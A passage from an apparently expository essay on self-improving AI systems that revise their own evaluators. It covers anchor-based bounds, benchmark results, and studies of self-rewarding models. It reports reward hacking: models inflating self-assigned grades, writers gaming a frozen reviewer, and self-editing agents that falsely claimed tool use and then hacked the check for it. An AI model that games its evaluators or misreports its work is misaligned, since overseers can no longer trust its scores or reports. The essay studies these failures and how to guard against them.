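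The bound has the same form as the 2ε bound between utility functions, but it applies to the scores of evaluators instead of the returns of policies. An evaluator can score higher on the anchor and still be worse at judging the policies the agent later finds. Suppose the company's anchor is 100 parcels that P0 delivered, which the customers labelled as satisfactory or not. Five arrived on time but damaged. E2 ignores damage, so it misjudges those five and scores 0.95. It would replace an evaluator that scores 0.92 because it notices all damage but wrongly rejects eight good parcels. Once the agent adopts P2, however, up to 25 parcels in 100 may arrive on time but damaged, and E2 will approve them all.

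The bound also covers only the items in the anchor. If the system uses the same items at every checkpoint, it may select evaluators that suit those items by luck. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, calculate what a guarantee for new items requires. Suppose the system compares at most K candidates in each of T rounds and draws m fresh items per round. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true improvement of every candidate is then at least its measured improvement minus

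√( 2·ln(KT/δ) / m )

The derivation is for changes to an agent's software, but the same statistics apply to an evaluator's score. With 10 candidates, 10 rounds and δ = 0.05, 100 fresh items per round leave a margin of 0.39, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 6,100 per round. Keeping a reused set secret or correcting for the number of comparisons doesn't fix the problem, because later candidates still depend on earlier results. Iacob and colleagues reuse their anchor during the search, but they test the final agents on separate data.

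### Results on code, papers and proofs

In the revised version of their June 2026 paper, Iacob and colleagues compare their system with a similar search that keeps its evaluators frozen. The table shows the best agent each search found.

| Task | Frozen evaluators | Changing evaluators | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 75.0% | 82.1% | 28 held-out tasks |
| Polyglot (shorter programming tasks) | 69.9% | 71.7% | 166 held-out tasks |
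| Acceptance of machine-written papers | 21.8% | 40.5% | 100 papers, four automated reviewers |
| Olympiad proofs, mean score out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | 20 problems, three automated graders |

The difference is two tasks on DeepSWE (23 against 21) and three on Polyglot, so chance could explain either. In both cases the programming agent always had ordinary software tests to learn from. The changing evaluator was a code reviewer that gave a second opinion on each patch (a proposed change to the code).

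On DeepSWE, this reviewer may have contributed little. The system replaced it 11 times, and its anchor score rose from 0.03 to 0.22 over the first three replacements and reached 0.48 by the last. Yet every reviewer before the final one approved more than 80% of the patches that failed the software tests. The final reviewer approved 21% of the failing patches, but only 35% of the passing ones. The best programming agent appeared after three replacements, while the reviewer still approved nearly everything, so the reviewer's verdicts can hardly explain the gain. A more likely explanation is that most of the accepted edits changed code that the programmer and the reviewer shared, so work on one also improved the other.

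The reviewers' history also shows that a higher anchor score can come with little improvement in practice. For most of the run, the score rose while the reviewers' judgements of new patches remained almost useless.

The result for papers is larger and doesn't depend on the extra computing. The search that reached 40.5% used about five times as many tokens (units of text that the model reads or writes) as the baseline, but the figure was still 38.8% with roughly equal computing. One of the four reviewers on the panel came from the system itself, but acceptance still rises from 25.7% to 43.7% without it. However, no human expert read the papers, and the automated reviewers disagree widely. One accepted 5% of the best writer's papers and another accepted 86%.

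The proof result is weaker. The standard errors are about 0.4 points, and a human-designed system for Olympiad problems scored 4.07. Without the grader that developed alongside it, the new prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

When the reviewer was frozen in a separate experiment, the writer learned to satisfy it so well that the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set. That reviewer judged 78% of the anchor papers correctly, compared with 91% to 95% for the reviewers in runs that allowed replacement. Turning off erasure lowered accuracy on the anchor papers only from 95% to 93%, well within the margin of error. But without erasure, old scores accumulated until the system stopped replacing reviewers and kept returning to the same agents.

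### Winners within an epoch

The programming agent is scored against software tests, and the reviewers and graders against human labels, so their scores can be compared across epochs. The paper writer and the prover have no fixed outside standard of their own. Their scores come from whichever evaluator was frozen at the time, so Iacob and colleagues name a best writer for each epoch but not for the whole search.

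Suppose one writer gets 60% of its papers accepted in the first epoch, and another gets 45% accepted in the second, under a stricter reviewer. The second writer might be better or worse than the first. Having the second reviewer grade both would only show which writer that reviewer scores higher. To compare writers from different epochs, the researchers had to give the writers' papers to a fixed panel after the search.

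A do-no-worse guarantee for the writer can therefore hold only within an epoch. Even there, the system doesn't provide one automatically, because it searches for high-scoring agents without certifying each change. Across epochs, the only guarantee is about the reviewer's anchor score.

### Leniency towards machine-written papers

An anchor can't correct errors on kinds of work it doesn't include. The anchor for papers contains only human-written papers, and the reviewer from the baseline search accepted machine-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones.

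Iacob and colleagues therefore add an "adversarial pool". When a new reviewer replaces an old one, the machine-written papers that the old one had accepted go into the pool, and later candidates earn points for rejecting them. The new score is

Q_P = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r_P/4

p₊ is the share of good anchor papers the reviewer accepts, p₋ is the share of poor ones it rejects, and r_P is the share of the pool it rejects.

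The reviewer selected with this score accepted 32% of the human papers in the test set and 29% to 31% of the papers by the system's own writers, so it was about equally strict on both. But it agreed with only 80% of the human decisions, compared with 84% for the system's reviewers before the pool and 88% for the lenient reviewer from the baseline search.

The guarantee gets weaker too. The score now depends on the pool, which changes with each replacement, so the bound gains another term:

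Q_P,next(new) ≥ Q_P(old) − 2η − δ

where δ is the most that exchanging one pool for the next can change any evaluator's score. The pool has a weight of one quarter, so δ can be as large as 0.25. The bound no longer protects the anchor score by itself, since a reviewer can make up for mistakes on human papers by rejecting more of the pool.

The pool is also a sound standard only if every paper in it deserves rejection, and nobody checked this. If the writers began to produce good papers, reviewers would still get credit for rejecting them.

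### Models that learn from their own judgements

Other systems let a language model grade its own answers and then train it on the grades, without any fixed outside standard. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. Each round of training therefore makes the answers the model already favours more likely, whether or not they are correct.

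In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) measured what happens when a model can set its own reward. They trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles. After each answer, the model gave itself a grade between 0 and 1. That grade was the reward in one condition, while in another the model still graded itself but was rewarded according to an outside measure of quality.

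When Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models, was rewarded with its own grades for its summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed near 0.05. With an outside reward, quality was about 0.20. Separating the grade from the reward removed the incentive to raise grades further, but they remained about 0.55 too high on average. The effect was much smaller for film reviews, where the model's grades for itself exceeded its accuracy by about 0.20. Both models are small by current standards, and choosing a high grade is about the simplest way to cheat. Still, the result matches the theorem that hedonistic agents do best by adopting a utility function that always equals 1.

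Self-judgement can also work well at first. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems. The reward depended on the probability that the same model, as it changed during training, answered "Yes" when asked whether its solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained with the true answers. With further training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model's solutions had become formulaic assurances that the answer was right.

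In this experiment, averaging the judgements of four different models didn't prevent the collapse, but giving the judge the true answers to a small share of the problems helped. Accuracy stayed stable with answers to 10% of the problems and fell only slightly with answers to 1%.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the gap between a model's approval of its own answers and their correctness, using an answer key that neither the model nor the judge saw. A 4-billion-parameter model answered 1,319 mathematics problems in a format that discouraged reasoning, judged its own answers, and trained on the results. The share of answers it approved rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20.

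The gap between the judge's approval rate and the model's accuracy can never exceed 1 minus that accuracy, because a judge can at most approve every answer. A model that is usually right therefore gives its judge fewer wrong answers to approve, as the results show.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter model, little reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
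| 8-billion-parameter model, little reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4-billion-parameter model, step-by-step reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4-billion-parameter model, factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

Zhou had to suppress the model's reasoning to produce the largest gaps, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.20 is not typical of ordinary training.

Freezing the judge doesn't solve the problem. Zhou used the original, untrained judge to grade the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers. It approved 65% of those the model gave before training and 89% of those it gave after, because the wrong answers had become more convincing. Rentschler and Roberts also found that accuracy eventually declined under two of their frozen judges. A frozen evaluator keeps scores comparable over time, but it is a useful anchor only if the agent can't easily find work that the evaluator overrates.

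Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's. The judge then approved 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was merely told to recompute the solution. This remedy requires a judge that can solve the problems itself.

Drift isn't inevitable either. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trains a model with a judge whose stated probabilities are meant to match how often answers are correct. Over 25,600 answers in each run, the average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy, even though the judge hadn't seen answers of this kind during calibration. This is encouraging, but it comes from one small model on tasks with answer keys, and without those keys nobody could have compared the reward with the true accuracy.

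### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

A check can also fail because the agent edits itself. The agents in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which rewrite their own code, sometimes claimed to have used software tools that they hadn't used. The researchers added an automatic check for these false claims and let the system try to reduce them. One edited agent scored highly on the check although the fault remained. The paper calls this "objective hacking" and reports that it happened more often when the agents could see the checking functions. Another agent made some progress on the fault without hacking the check.

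This case shows that a designer has to protect everything a score depends on. If an agent can alter the evidence a check relies on, the check isn't independent of the agent, even if its code never changes. Hiding the check helped, but the agent could still alter that evidence.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets meta-agents edit the evaluators but not the program that runs the tests and records the scores. Meta-agents also never see the validation results that determine which agents and evaluators survive. These restrictions are a narrower version of the protected verification layer in the Statistical Gödel Machine, which also protects the evaluator.

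Two other systems from 2026 make a similar division between what can change and what stays fixed. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model edits the prompts, tools and control code around itself, while the model and the evaluator stay fixed. The system tests each edit on two sets of tasks, one of them held out, and accepts it only if the success rate rises on at least one set and falls on neither. Success rates rose on both sets in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. This was to be expected, because the system used the same two sets to choose which edits to accept. Wei and colleagues point out that results on the held-out set are not independent evidence, because the system used that set repeatedly during the search.

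*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) lets an agent rewrite any part of the code that runs it, including the code it uses to propose further edits. The agent can't change the graders, the held-out tasks or the interface that executes it. With two of the four models tested, the agent improved by about 5 percentage points on held-out tasks, but with one of the weaker models it ended up worse than the 49-line program it had started from. The loss showed up in the outside graders' scores, but the system didn't prevent it because it installs a new version if it runs properly and isn't too long, without requiring a higher score. Protecting the evaluator makes a do-no-worse guarantee possible, but the system still has to use the evaluator to reject bad changes.

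### Whether an anchor only moves the problem

One objection is that if an agent needs an anchor to judge its evaluators, someone needs a further standard to judge the anchor, and so on. If the anchor is wrong, the system will choose evaluators that share the anchor's mistakes, and the 2η bound will still hold for each of them.

Iacob and colleagues largely concede this. They write that a weak, noisy or biased anchor lets evaluators drift from one epoch to the next, and that their own labels, which are past decisions on papers and human grades for proofs, are imperfect. Even a good anchor holds evaluators to the distinctions it already makes. If human reviewers tend to reject unfamiliar ideas, a reviewer that correctly valued such ideas would score lower. Going beyond the anchor requires an additional objective, such as the adversarial pool, and the anchor can't be used to test whether that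 objective is good.

Schmidhuber took the opposite approach. He let the original Gödel machine rewrite even its proof searcher, and he attributes the machine's optimality to this total self-reference. A system with a fixed anchor and a protected scoring program gives up that self-reference, and it can never adopt a better anchor by itself.

The regress has to stop somewhere, and some stopping places are better than others. Schmidhuber's machine also starts from axioms that people chose, and Milawa's original checker had to be trusted or verified from outside. An anchor gives the regress a fixed stopping point that people can inspect. A person can read 100 labelled papers and argue about particular labels, which is much harder to do with the weights of a neural network that has revised its own standards 11 times.

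A fixed anchor also limits how errors accumulate. If its scores for evaluators are off by at most some amount, a series of replacements, however long, can lower the evaluator's true quality by at most twice that amount, apart from estimation errors. The same reasoning applies to a fixed but inaccurate reward function. There is no such limit when each evaluator approves its own successor.

Judging an evaluator can also be easier than judging the things it evaluates. Judging a new paper takes an expert's time, but an evaluator of papers can be tested against existing decisions on thousands of past papers. The same may be true of deliveries, where nobody can say in advance how a new policy will do, but an evaluator can be tested against what customers have said about which parcels satisfied them. This advantage disappears when people can't label examples reliably, as might happen if an agent's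 work became too difficult for them to judge.

I find the reply convincing for systems like these, but it justifies a fixed anchor only while the anchor resembles the work being evaluated. An anchor becomes less reliable with repeated use, and agents move on to kinds of work it doesn't contain, so people will have to add labels or replace it from time to time. When they do, they are changing the evaluator themselves, and they can't use the old anchor to certify the new one.
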